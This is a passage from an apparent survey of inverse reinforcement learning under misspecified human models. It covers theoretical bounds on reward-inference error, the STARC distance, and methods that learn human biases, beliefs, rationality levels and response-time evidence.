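Hong and colleagues ask how large the error in the inferred reward can be when the human model is only slightly wrong. They describe the reward by a few numbers, or *parameters*, such as how much reaching a goal is worth. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and the error in the human model as the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the ones the model predicts.

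Their first theorem shows that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any human model and any set of demonstrations, there is a planner that is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and for every reward, and for which the demonstrated actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

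Hong and colleagues give an example with a single action between 0 and 1, like the position of a dial. A person wants low settings but is also strongly biased towards a tiny interval next to 1. The interval is so narrow that her overall behaviour barely differs from what the learner's model predicts. But if the only demonstration is a setting of 1, the learner infers that she wants high settings. Hong and colleagues don't expect this to happen often, because the bias falls exactly on the demonstrated actions. Although those actions are individually the most likely, someone with this bias would rarely land in such a narrow interval. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every planner and every set of demonstrations, but it doesn't show that typical biases are dangerous.

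Their second theorem is more encouraging. It requires *strong log-concavity*, which means roughly that the fit between the reward and the person's choices has a single peak and falls away from it at least as fast as a certain curve. A constant c measures how sharply it falls. On average over the demonstrations the learner might see:

squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions at the true reward

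With unlimited data, the learner picks the reward that best fits the person's choices, so that reward fits them at least as well as the true reward does. The true reward falls short of a perfect fit by the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and those the human model predicts from the true reward. If this divergence is small and the fit worsens quickly away from the best-fitting reward, the true reward must be close to the one the learner picked.

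In the earlier banner example, the learner inferred that flight B was better by 1 when A was actually better by 1, and the KL divergence was 0.46. If the designer knows that the gap lies between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2 and the bound on the squared error is 4.7. The actual squared error is 4, so the bound holds and is fairly tight, even though the learner has the traveller's preference backwards. The divergence would have to be below about 0.1 to guarantee the right booking.

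The bound also applies to the squared error, so the error itself may shrink more slowly than the divergence. If the divergence falls by a factor of 100, the bound on the error falls by only a factor of 10.

### How loose the bound becomes

A designer who doesn't know a person's real choice probabilities can't calculate the divergence. Hong and colleagues therefore also derive bounds for particular biases. If the person chooses noisily but is wrong about the dynamics, then:

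KL divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward / (1 − γ)² × Δ

Δ is the largest error in her beliefs about any action, found by adding up the differences between the believed and actual probabilities of its outcomes. Suppose there are five actions, no reward is larger than 1 and γ is 0.99. Then (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, and the bound is 100,000 × Δ.

If she thinks an action succeeds 81% of the time when the true rate is 80%, Δ is 0.02 and the bound on the divergence is 2,000. The banner reversed the inferred preference with a divergence of only 0.46. For the bound to be that low, her beliefs about every action would have to be accurate to about two parts in a million. The bound on the divergence must then be multiplied by 2/c to bound the error in the reward.

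Discounting has a similar bound, with (1 − γ)² replaced by (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂), where γ₁ is the person's discount factor and γ₂ is the learner's. With factors of 0.98 and 0.99 and the same five actions, the bound allows a divergence of 500. These bounds guarantee that the divergence shrinks to zero as the bias does, but in long tasks they are far too loose for a designer to judge whether a given bias is acceptable. The actual errors may be smaller than the bounds allow, so finding their usual size requires experiments.

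### Simulated biases and ten real players

Hong and colleagues ran their first experiments on three small grids. A simulated person could travel past lava to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, with a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. The learner was given everything about the grid except the goal's value, which it had to infer within a range of 1 to 4. It modeled the person as noisily rational, but she either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future.

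In all three grids, a small divergence came with a small error in the goal's inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. On one grid, errors about slipping distorted the inferred reward much faster than on the others, but they also increased the divergence faster. The same mistaken belief can therefore be harmful in one environment but not in another, depending on how much it changes what the person does.

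The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines accelerated the craft, while others were still learning to play. The second bias doesn't correspond to changing one number in a planning formula, so it is a useful check on the theory.

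Ten people also played a simplified version of the game. They tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the pooled records and treated it as the true planner. They then gave the learner human models that mixed a near-optimal player with the imitation network in different proportions. As the imitation network's share grew, the error in the inferred position fell, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the reward.

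This is good evidence that nothing disastrous happens between a poor model and a perfect one on this path, but the path ends at the planner that generated the data, and each step removes a little of every bias at once. Psychologists usually improve a model by adding one bias at a time, which can make it worse. Suppose a banner adds 2 to the apparent value of flight B, while loyalty to an airline adds 2 to flight A. A learner that ignores both biases infers the correct gap because they cancel, while one that models only the loyalty infers a gap that is wrong by 2. The second learner's model includes more of the traveller's real psychology but is further from the traveller's actual choices, and Hong and colleagues' theorem concerns only that distance.

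Each experiment also had only one unknown number. The position of a landing pad has no hidden scale and nothing that could cancel out, so the ambiguities behind Skalse and Abate's results didn't arise.

### Measuring how far apart two rankings are

In 2024, Skalse and Abate replaced their yes-or-no standards with a measure of distance. They rejected the straight-line distance that Hong and colleagues use because it can be badly misleading about behaviour. In the seat and hotel example, gaps of 1 and 3 are far from gaps of 100 and 300 by that measure, yet both pairs give the same ranking. Gaps of 0.01 and 0.03 are very close to gaps of −0.01 and −0.03, but they give opposite rankings.

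Their alternative is the *STARC distance*, which Skalse and other colleagues had introduced the year before. It takes three steps:

1. Among all the versions of a reward that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, find the one with the smallest numbers (technically, the smallest sum of squares). This removes amounts that cancel out.
2. Divide the result by its length, so that the scale no longer matters.
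3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

| STARC distance | Relation between the two rewards |
|---|---|
| 0 | They rank all policies in the same order |
| 0.46 | The true and inferred gaps in the seat and hotel example |
| 0.5 | They point 60 degrees apart, or one of them is indifferent between all policies |
| 0.71 | They point at right angles, so neither carries information about the other |
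| 1 | They rank all policies in opposite orders |

Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly at right angles, but their formula gives 0.71 for a right angle. A distance of 0.5 is still large. In the seat and hotel example, a distance of 0.46 was enough for the learner to give up the more valuable option for the less valuable one.

The STARC distance limits regret. If an assistant switches to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as its current one, the loss in true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. A large distance always means that some such switch causes a large loss. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

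### Why small errors can still be dangerous

Using this distance, Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann learner tolerates a person's errors exactly when she behaves just as a Boltzmann-rational person would if her reward were slightly different from the true one. The allowed difference depends on the size of the reward, after removing the amounts that cancel.

A banner that makes the traveller act as if flight B were worth 0.1 more has this form. When A is better by 1, the learner infers a gap of 0.9, but when A is better by only 0.05, it infers that B is better. The definition of robustness covers every reward a person might have, so a bias of fixed size always fails it, because the bias can reverse a weak enough preference.

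When a preference is weak, even a tiny bias can reverse the inferred preference. If beta is 1, the traveller picks A 50.5% of the time when A is better by 0.02, and 49.5% of the time when B is better by 0.02. An error of one percentage point in the observed frequency therefore turns one preference into its opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that every human model has this weakness if its predictions change continuously with the reward, as they do in the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. However small the error in the observed policy, there are two rewards with opposite rankings for which the model predicts policies that differ by no more than that error.

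One could object that a mistake about a preference this weak hardly matters. Skalse and Abate consider excluding such cases by requiring rewards to have a minimum size, but this doesn't work because a reward can contain large bonuses that cancel, like the one at the hub airport, and still make one policy barely better than another.

The designer would do better to measure what is at stake after removing the amounts that cancel, rule out people with almost nothing at stake, and set an upper limit on rewards. If the discount factor and dynamics are known, two rewards with clearly different rankings must then produce choice probabilities that differ by at least some fixed margin. An error smaller than this margin can't make one reward's probabilities match the other's. The margin may be very small, however, and the argument doesn't give its size.

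Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a learner can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 if its discount factor differs even slightly from the person's. The same holds if its model of the dynamics is even slightly wrong about the outcome of a single action in a single situation. Skalse and Abate's earlier guess that nearly correct assumptions would give nearly correct rankings is therefore not guaranteed to hold.

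A deposit shows how this is possible. Suppose the traveller can deposit 955 today and get 1,000 back tomorrow. The offer is worth −5 to her if her discount factor is 0.95, and 5 if it is 0.96. A difference of 0.01 changes the sign because two large sums almost cancel. If the factors were 0.95 and 0.951, a larger deposit could have the same effect. The theorem allows deposits of any size, so any difference between the factors can matter, however small.

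### Worst cases and likely cases

Skalse and Abate object to the choice of distance in Hong and colleagues' analysis and to its assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. They also call strong log-concavity opaque and point out that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it usually holds.

The objection about distance is correct in general but weaker when a reward has only a few well-chosen parameters. The grid experiments fixed the waypoint's value at 1, which set the scale of the reward, and let the learner change only the goal's value. On that scale, inferring 2.9 instead of 3 is clearly a small error. Hong and colleagues don't measure performance directly because the point of inferring a reward is to use it in new environments, and both groups agree that some environments magnify any small disagreement between the inferred and true rewards.

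Hong and colleagues assume a single best reward to separate misspecification from the problem of several rewards fitting equally well. This makes the theorem easier to interpret but leaves out cases where the two problems combine. In one such case, the slippery grid example, a wrong belief about the dynamics is harmful because it makes an otherwise harmless ambiguity matter.

The objection to log-concavity is the most serious. The condition implies that as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues themselves found a three-by-three grid where this fails, because going up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They also warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition doesn't hold could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

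The condition as they state it is also strong, because it must hold for every single choice. One choice between two flights can reveal only one combination of the weights on price and comfort, so it can't produce a sharp peak in both weights at once. The condition therefore fails for a Boltzmann learner with two unknown weights and two options per question. But the argument for the unlimited-data case requires a sharp peak only in the average fit over all the questions, and only for the learner's own human model. A varied enough set of questions can provide such a peak, and a designer can check for it without knowing how people really err.

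The larger disagreement is over which rewards a guarantee should cover. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover every possible reward, so a single bad case rules out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a human model might fail this test and still give good results for most people. A designer could instead choose a set of likely rewards, such as simple ones, and check whether the human model is robust within that set. If it is, the inferred reward will probably be close to the true one, as long as the true reward probably belongs to the set and the learner searches only within it.

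Limiting the size of rewards can limit the harm from a wrong discount factor. If the assumed and true discount factors are 0.95 and 0.96, in either order, the error in valuing a reward received one step later is 1% of that reward. If no reward exceeds 100, the error is at most 1, so over a single step it can't reverse a preference between options that differ in value by 5. Hong and colleagues include such a limit in their bounds on errors in discounting and dynamics, which is one reason those bounds shrink to zero while those in Skalse and Abate's theorems don't.

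But a limit on each reward doesn't help much in a long task, where small distortions accumulate. The membership card involved no large sums, but an error of 0.01 in the discount factor still halved the inferred benefit. This happened because the card's benefits continued indefinitely, and a discount factor of 0.99 gives such a stream about twice the value that 0.98 does. Hong and colleagues' bounds are so loose at high discount factors because distortions can accumulate in this way. A learner that infers long-term goals therefore needs a much more accurate estimate of how people discount the future than one that infers which of two flights someone prefers.

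In their later synthesis, Skalse and Abate treat misspecification and ambiguity within one framework, and present the analysis as a way to find out how much misspecification researchers must remove to make inferences reliable. In 2024 they recommended checking inferred rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and designing systems that allow for errors in the reward they pursue. They did not conclude that designers should abandon inverse reinforcement learning.

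### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Most of these theorems concern demonstrations, though Skalse and Abate's 2023 framework can in principle cover any kind of data. For comparisons, the Borda result described earlier is a simple case where the wrong human model is safe. Suppose the probability that a person picks the better option depends only on the gap in value and rises with it, but doesn't follow the logistic curve. A better option then wins more often than a worse one against every opponent. If the learner sees every pair equally often and has unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry formula puts all the options in the right order.

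The inferred gaps can still be wrong. In the earlier chain of five options with normal noise, the options are evenly spaced, each beats the next 75% of the time, and the best loses to the worst about once in 290 comparisons. A learner that assumes the logistic curve and sees only comparisons between the two worst options, and between the best and the worst, infers gaps of 1.1 and 5.7. The larger gap is then about 5.1 times the smaller one, but the true ratio is 4. The learner would therefore choose a gamble with a 22% chance of the best option and a 78% chance of the worst over getting the second worst for certain, even though the traveller would be better off with the second worst.

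An error that distorts the sizes of the inferred values but keeps their order is harmless for an assistant that only has to pick the best item from a list. It matters for choosing between gambles, and for training a language model, where the size of the reward determines how far the model moves from its starting point. Even the order can be wrong if raters' mistakes depend on something other than the gap in value. For example, a rater who trusts a confident tone may prefer the worse of two responses.

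Guo (2026) makes a stronger claim about comparison data in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis on theoretical limits of AI systems. Guo argues that the amount of data preference learning needs jumps as soon as the preference model is misspecified at all, rather than rising gradually as the model gets worse. How much this matters in practice depends on the accuracy a designer needs. In the five-option example, a moderate number of comparisons would be enough to get the order right, but no number would correct the gaps.

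## Attempts to model and learn human biases

A designer can make a human model less wrong by fitting parts of it to data. Data alone can't determine the whole model, because any reward fits any behaviour under some planner, so each method also needs an assumption that connects people's mistakes to their values. Methods range from those where the designer names the biases in advance and the learner estimates only their strength to those where the learner tries to work out a person's whole planner from examples.

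### False beliefs and temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from a few short walks across a map. The person is looking for somewhere to eat, and the map shows a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical donut stores. In one walk, a woman called Alice starts along the shortest path to the cafe but turns off and eats at a donut store. This can't be the best route whatever she likes, because the other donut store is closer to where she started.

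Evans and colleagues explain Alice's walk by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + k × d) of its value and k sets the strength of the bias. They also give each restaurant two values, one on arrival and one a step later, so a donut can be tempting now and regretted afterwards. In an illustrative case, k is 1, a donut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, and the cafe is worth 2 and then 3. The cafe is worth more in total, 5 compared with 2, but Alice changes her mind on the way.

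| Where Alice is | Steps to the donut store | Steps to the cafe | Donut after discounting | Cafe after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 8 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Next to the donut store | 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.10 |

Alice is *naive*, meaning she doesn't foresee this change, whereas a *sophisticated* person with the same preferences does. Beth, the second character, takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store.

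The learner receives the map and the observed steps. It considers every combination of five properties: how much the person values each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of the bias, how strongly she discounts, and how noisy her choices are. Every value within a set range starts equally likely. For each combination, the learner simulates how such a person would plan, calculates the probability of the observed steps and applies Bayes' rule. It rounds continuous quantities to a limited set of values so that it can check every combination. This works on a small map, but the number of combinations multiplies with every bias the designer adds.

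From Alice's walk, the learner infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, or she would not have set out for the cafe, but not so much more that she could resist the donut. A learner that doesn't assume she knows the area has another possible explanation, which is that she didn't know the nearer donut store was open. These explanations call for different help. If Alice is naive, an assistant might steer her away from the store, but if she didn't know about the nearer one, it should just tell her.

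Evans and colleagues also showed the learner three walks by one person, who ate at a donut store twice and at the cafe once. The learner assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the cafe. A learner that didn't model hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and could explain the cafe visit only as noise.

Three tests measured whether people would explain the walks as the learner did. In the first, 120 people who had already seen walks suggesting a preference for the cafe rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, people without this background wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth. The three most common kinds were also the three that the learner scored highest, and false beliefs and simple preferences came ahead of temptation. In the third, 50 people judged the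 set of three walks, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split.

No real person made the choices in these tests, so there were no real values to recover. The agreement between the learner and human observers shows that the learner interprets behaviour roughly as people do. If observers share a mistaken view of why someone keeps buying donuts, the learner may reproduce it. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard for judging the learner as a priority for later work.

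The list of biases determines how the model separates error from values. Hyperbolic discounting specifies which part of Alice's behaviour is a mistake, because the model defines her values by how she would weigh outcomes without the discount. Someone who thinks Alice values enjoying the moment would separate error from values differently, and observing her walks couldn't settle the disagreement.

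### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) replace the list of biases with one general kind of error. They assume that people choose well given what they believe, but may be wrong about how their actions change the environment.

Suppose a traveller thinks that changing planes takes 30 minutes when it usually takes an hour. Her assistant knows that on business trips she has to arrive as early as possible, yet she keeps booking 40-minute connections and missing them. Because it knows her goal, the assistant can attribute the missed flights to a false belief about how long changing planes takes. When she books a 40-minute connection for a holiday, the assistant has no reason to conclude that she hardly minds missing her flight.

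A learner can't find such a belief by recording what follows each action, because the record contains what happened and she acted on what she expected. Reddy and colleagues instead search for beliefs under which her actions would have made sense. They use the maximum-entropy model from earlier, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), but they calculate Q from the outcomes she believes in:

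Q of an action = average, over the outcomes she expects, of (reward + γ × log of the sum of exp(Q) over the next actions)

The algorithm adjusts the beliefs and the Q values together to make her observed actions as probable as possible. It adds a penalty whenever the Q values violate the equation, so the algorithm can't explain an action by giving it a high Q value that the beliefs it attributes to her don't justify.

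Demonstrations of a single task would not be enough to infer what a person believes each button does. If the only goal is in the top corner of a grid, a belief that every button leads straight to that corner explains any button she presses. With several goals, one set of beliefs has to explain her behaviour for all of them. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce, as if she had meant to press a different button. This helped when a simulated user mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but had inconsistent effects when the mix-up varied from place to place.

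In another simulation, the user behaved as if the arrow keys set an object's speed, when the keys actually changed its acceleration. The user kept overshooting the target or leaving the screen. The algorithm correctly inferred, from 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets, that the user believed the object had no inertia.

The simulations also tested whether knowing the user's beliefs about the buttons helps with inferring values. On a small grid, a standard learner that assumed the user understood the buttons failed to recover the reward. The same learner recovered it accurately when it used beliefs learned from other tasks. A third learner inferred the reward and the beliefs at the same time, without any known rewards. It did better than chance but much worse than the learner that used previously learned beliefs. Reddy and colleagues see this result as consistent with the impossibility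 theorem.

Their study of real people measured the effect of assistance. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used, for 45 rounds with help and 45 without. The participants played as though they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm inferred that their actions would have suited a slower version of the game. The assistant inferred where a player expected each button press to take the craft, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that position under the real physics.

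With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also switched actions more often, 84 times a minute instead of 18. However, the craft moved 30% more slowly on average, which might make the game easier whatever the players believed. The study is good evidence that the learned beliefs were useful, but it did not test whether they help to infer a real person's unknown reward.

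To separate values from error, the method assumes that the person is really pursuing the known reward in the training tasks and holds the same beliefs in the later ones. If the traveller books tight connections at work because she enjoys the rush, the assistant will misread both kinds of trip. The models of beliefs were also simple, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous-movement tasks, and Reddy and colleagues say larger models would need stronger restrictions.

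### Estimating how reliable people are

A learner can also estimate only how much error people make, without identifying what kind it is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), fit a separate beta for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. These types of feedback differ in difficulty, since guiding a robot through a whole task is often harder than saying which of two routes is better.

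Researchers calibrate beta by telling a person which reward to pursue, collecting feedback, and choosing the beta that makes this feedback most probable. For example, if the person picks the better option in 15 of 20 comparisons between options whose rewards differ by 1, the best-fitting beta is about 1.1, but it falls to about 0.4 if they pick it in only 12. The experiments used four calibration rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each. The learner then had to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

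Ghosal and colleagues first tested this on simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model as they moved around grids with coloured squares. For very noisy people, inferences using the fitted beta were much better than those using the usual default of 1, and about as good as those using the true beta. For fairly reliable people the choice mattered less, because underestimating beta harmed the inferences less than overestimating it.

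Overestimating beta can do more harm than underestimating it, because the exponential formula gives wrong answers almost no probability when beta is high. A learner that overestimates beta can therefore reject the true reward after one or two wrong answers, while a learner that underestimates it only needs more answers to reach the same confidence.

Ghosal and colleagues also argue that assuming a low beta does no harm when a person never errs, because her true reward then fits her choices best under any assumed beta. This is too strong, because if she always picks the better of two flights, a reward that exaggerates the gap between them fits her choices even better than the true one.

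They then simulated people with three of the biases from Chan and colleagues' list. The fitted beta generally improved on the default for short-sighted people and for people who judge an experience by its best moment, but not for optimists and pessimists. For all three biases, a learner that knew the exact bias often did far better than one with a fitted beta. These results suggest that Chan and colleagues' Boltzmann learner would have avoided some of its losses if they had fitted its beta instead of fixing it at 10.

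The optimists' best-fitting beta varied a lot from one reward to another, so a beta calibrated on one task did not suit the next. When the optimism was extreme, no reward combined with the Boltzmann formula could reproduce their behaviour well. The formula closely fitted the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people, and their beta hardly varied between tasks. But nearly every reward fitted equally well, so a good fit and a stable beta don't guarantee that the learner has found the right values.

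In a user study on the same kind of grid, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Ghosal and colleagues made the demonstrations hard by making the controls sometimes slip. The learner calibrated beta on four rewards before inferring the fifth. Fitting beta improved the inferences from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people almost always got right.

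Knowing the reward also lets the learner rule out a negative beta, which would mean that the person picks the worse option most of the time. But this works only if the person adopts the reward she has been given. A traveller who pretends to care only about price may answer more carelessly than she does when spending her own money. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that getting someone to adopt a calibration reward may be difficult outside an experiment, and they chose the procedure for its simplicity.

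### Learning the whole planner

Shah and colleagues drop the assumption that error follows a particular formula. They represent the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a probability for each action. The network is a *differentiable planner*, so a program can calculate how a small change to the network or the reward would alter the predicted actions. The program can therefore adjust either one, holding the other fixed, until the predictions match the person's behaviour.

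The network is a *value iteration network*, which performs an approximate Bellman update ten times. A person's bias can appear as a distorted update. For example, the network might learn to exaggerate the probability of each move's most likely outcome, even though no one specified overconfidence in advance.

The impossibility theorem applies to this learner because a flexible enough network can reproduce any behaviour under any reward. Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so one simple planner must explain her behaviour in all of them. This excludes a planner that memorises her actions on each map, but it doesn't exclude a planner that minimises the negated reward, which is equally simple and consistent. They therefore add one of two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

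The first algorithm assumes that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then holds the network fixed and infers the rewards in the remaining tasks. It uses the same idea as Reddy and colleagues' method, but places far fewer restrictions on the kind of error.

The second algorithm assumes the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, uses it to make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjusts both together to fit the person's behaviour. Because the search starts near rational planning, it tends to find an explanation in which the person pursues her reward reasonably well.

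Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. One kind of person was unbiased, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each kind also had a version that made Boltzmann-random mistakes. For every kind, each algorithm received complete policies for 8,000 grids, and the first was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues then measured how much true reward an agent collected by planning for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

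| Human model | Average score, people without random mistakes | Average score, people with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal person | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann-rational person | 75% | 85% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network started near optimal, then trained jointly | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning formula, nothing learned | 96% | 48% |

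Both learning methods did at least about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions, and the designer didn't need to know which assumption suited the person. The gains were largest for noisy hyperbolic discounters. With known rewards, the learner scored almost 99% on them, compared with 74% to 77% for the Boltzmann assumption.

The last row shows how much using a neural network lowered the score. When the person was unbiased and made no random mistakes, the exact formula scored 98%, while the two learning methods scored between 86% and 89%. They lost about ten points because they used an approximate planner instead of an exact one. For people who made no random mistakes, learning the bias scored no higher on average than assuming optimality with the same network. A formula that was slightly wrong about the person's bias therefore usually worked better than a network trained to learn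 it.

The loss may arise because the network has only ten rounds of updating. In an exact calculation, each round carries information about a reward one step further, and a reward in the opposite corner of the grid can be 26 steps away. Errors in the network can also affect the inference step, which works backwards through it. If the network misjudges how a person would respond to a reward, the program may compensate by changing the reward it infers.

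The exact formula lost its advantage when people made random mistakes. It scored less than 9% on two kinds of noisy person, so it can't replace learning in general. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners need a compromise between relying on flexible networks and relying on what researchers already know about human biases.

Shah and colleagues suspect that a learner could score well on the grids just by finding the most valuable square, since an agent can go there and stay. A biased person who eventually reaches that square reveals where it is, so a learner that ignores her bias loses little. Learning the bias might have helped more in a task where the size of each reward mattered.

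Without the near-optimal start, joint training produced almost useless rewards, even though the network predicted the person's behaviour better than before. The table compares three learners on the unbiased person who makes no random mistakes. The predictions are for new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Learner | Next actions predicted correctly | Score of the inferred reward |
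|---|---|---|
| Joint training from a random start | 72% | 3% |
| Joint training from a near-optimal start | 64% | 89% |
| Exact planning formula | 26% | 98% |

Several actions are often equally good, which lowers all the prediction figures. Even so, the learners rank in the exact opposite order in the two columns. With a random start, the network and the reward together described the person's behaviour, but the reward alone did not describe what she wanted.

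Shah and colleagues expected the loss of accuracy from approximate planning to shrink as differentiable planners improved. Two later projects involving Dragan avoid this loss without improving the planners. Ghosal and colleagues fit a single number and use an exact formula for the planning. The Boltzmann policy distribution accounts for errors that a person repeats, but it was tested with the reward given rather than inferred. Neither project shows whether a better network would make learning the whole planner worthwhile.

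A better network would still need the same assumptions. Researchers can easily simulate seven thousand tasks with known rewards, but they can't collect that many from one person. Pooling data from many people would work only if they all planned in the same way. The assumption that a person plans in the same way everywhere is also doubtful. Shah and colleagues call it very strong, since people often have special habits for particular kinds of task.

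### Using response times

Economists have also tried using the time people take to choose as evidence of what they prefer. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, working paper 2018, revised and published 2021) shows that response times can sometimes reveal a preference without any assumption about the shape of the noise distribution.

In a random utility model, the gap that a traveller perceives between flights A and B varies around the true gap. If nothing is known about the shape of this variation, even unlimited choices can't reveal which flight is better for her. For example, A might look better by about 1 on 60% of occasions, and B by about 3 on the rest. She would then pick A 60% of the time, although the average gap favours B by about 0.6.

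Researchers often assume that the noise in people's choices is symmetric, as in the Boltzmann model for pairs. This excludes cases where a person usually chooses the option she values less on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example where the assumption produces the wrong answer. A person chooses between 1 for certain and a 5% chance of 20. Her attitude to risk varies from moment to moment, and she takes the certain payment 60% of the time. But in her less cautious moments the lottery looks much better to her, so on average she values it slightly more.

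Response times help because people usually decide faster when one option looks much better than the other. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) describes this as a basic property of models such as the drift-diffusion model. If B rarely looked better to the traveller, but looked much better when it did, she would choose B quickly. If her choices of B are not especially quick, the learner can rule out that explanation.

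The exact condition compares how many answers of each kind have arrived by every possible deadline. Let p be the probability of choosing A, F_A(t) the share of the A answers that take at most t seconds, and F_B(t) the same for the B answers. A is at least as good as B if:

p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t) for every t

A must not be behind at any deadline. If A is also strictly ahead at some deadline, A is strictly better. The table shows two illustrative sets of 100 choices.

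| Deadline | First set: A and B answers so far | Second set: A and B answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 and 5 | 5 and 25 |
| 2 seconds | 35 and 20 | 30 and 35 |
| None | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |

If the same pattern holds at every other deadline, we can infer from the first set that the traveller prefers A. We can't infer a preference from the second set because, although the traveller chooses A more often overall, the many quick choices of B might reflect large gaps in B's favour.

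The proof depends on a way of writing the average gap:

average gap = total, over all sizes s, of (chance that A looks better by more than s − chance that B looks better by more than s)

Larger gaps produce faster answers, so the answers that arrive by a given deadline are those with a gap above some size. The condition therefore guarantees that the difference in brackets is never negative, and so neither is the average. The learner doesn't need the exact answer time for each gap, only the fact that larger gaps produce faster answers.

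Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from any model with symmetric noise, and from standard models of accumulating evidence, meet the condition for the better option. A designer who believes in the Boltzmann model would therefore draw the same conclusions about which option is better, given enough data. In the lottery example, the fastest choices would all be for the lottery, but the certain payment would be chosen more often overall. Neither option would stay ahead at every deadline, so the learner would avoid the false conclusion but would not find the true one.

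A designer who does assume symmetric noise can learn more from response times. Suppose the traveller picks flight C over A 75% of the time and C over B 80% of the time, and has never compared A with B. For each pair, the learner divides the chance of the less common answer by that of the more common one, which gives one third for the first pair and one quarter for the second. It then finds the time within which she made the fastest third of her choices of C over A, and the same for the fastest quarter of her choices of C over B. Under symmetric noise, each of these times corresponds to a perceived gap in value of twice the average gap for that pair. If the time is longer for A, then A is closer to C in value, so she prefers A to B.

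Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report in the 2021 version that their tools generate remarkably accurate predictions. *Who Likes It More?* (2025) extends the use of response times to surveys, to work out which groups have a stronger preference when answers contain noise and bias.

The method makes fewer assumptions about noise than any human model in this field, but it still assumes that the noise averages to zero, so it doesn't correct systematic error. In the banner example, flight A is better by 1, but the banner makes B look better by 1 on average. With the Boltzmann model's symmetric noise, B would be ahead at every deadline, and the response times would confirm the wrong preference.

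### Recent methods and large models of choice

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes that a person's choices improve with experience, so her later choices are better evidence of what she wants. The assumption suits someone learning a new game, who sees the score after every attempt. It is less suited to the honours students in Buehler and colleagues' study, who will probably write only one thesis, and it fails for any bias that experience doesn't remove.

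The 2026 proposal to lower beta for biased answers relies on a language model's judgement instead, so its normative assumptions come from whatever that model learned about good and bad reasons for a choice. This may be reasonable, since people share many such judgements, but the learner inherits any mistakes in them.

Researchers have also fitted large models, such as Centaur (Binz et al., 2025), directly to records of human choices. Such a model could predict human error in far more detail than a formula with one parameter. However, training a model only to predict people's choices does not require it to represent their values separately from their mistakes. Even a model with an explicit internal reward can predict well while that reward is almost useless, as Shah and colleagues' jointly trained network shows.

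A large model of choice could still serve as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A designer would enter different possible goals, have the model predict how a person with each goal would choose, and compare the predictions with what the real person did. The training data must therefore include choices by people whose goals the designer knows, for example because experimenters paid them for points. The designer would then rely on the same assumption as Reddy and colleagues, that people make similar mistakes when pursuing an assigned goal and when pursuing their own. A large and varied set of experiments could test whether people make similar mistakes across assigned goals, but not whether they make similar mistakes when pursuing goals that nobody assigned.

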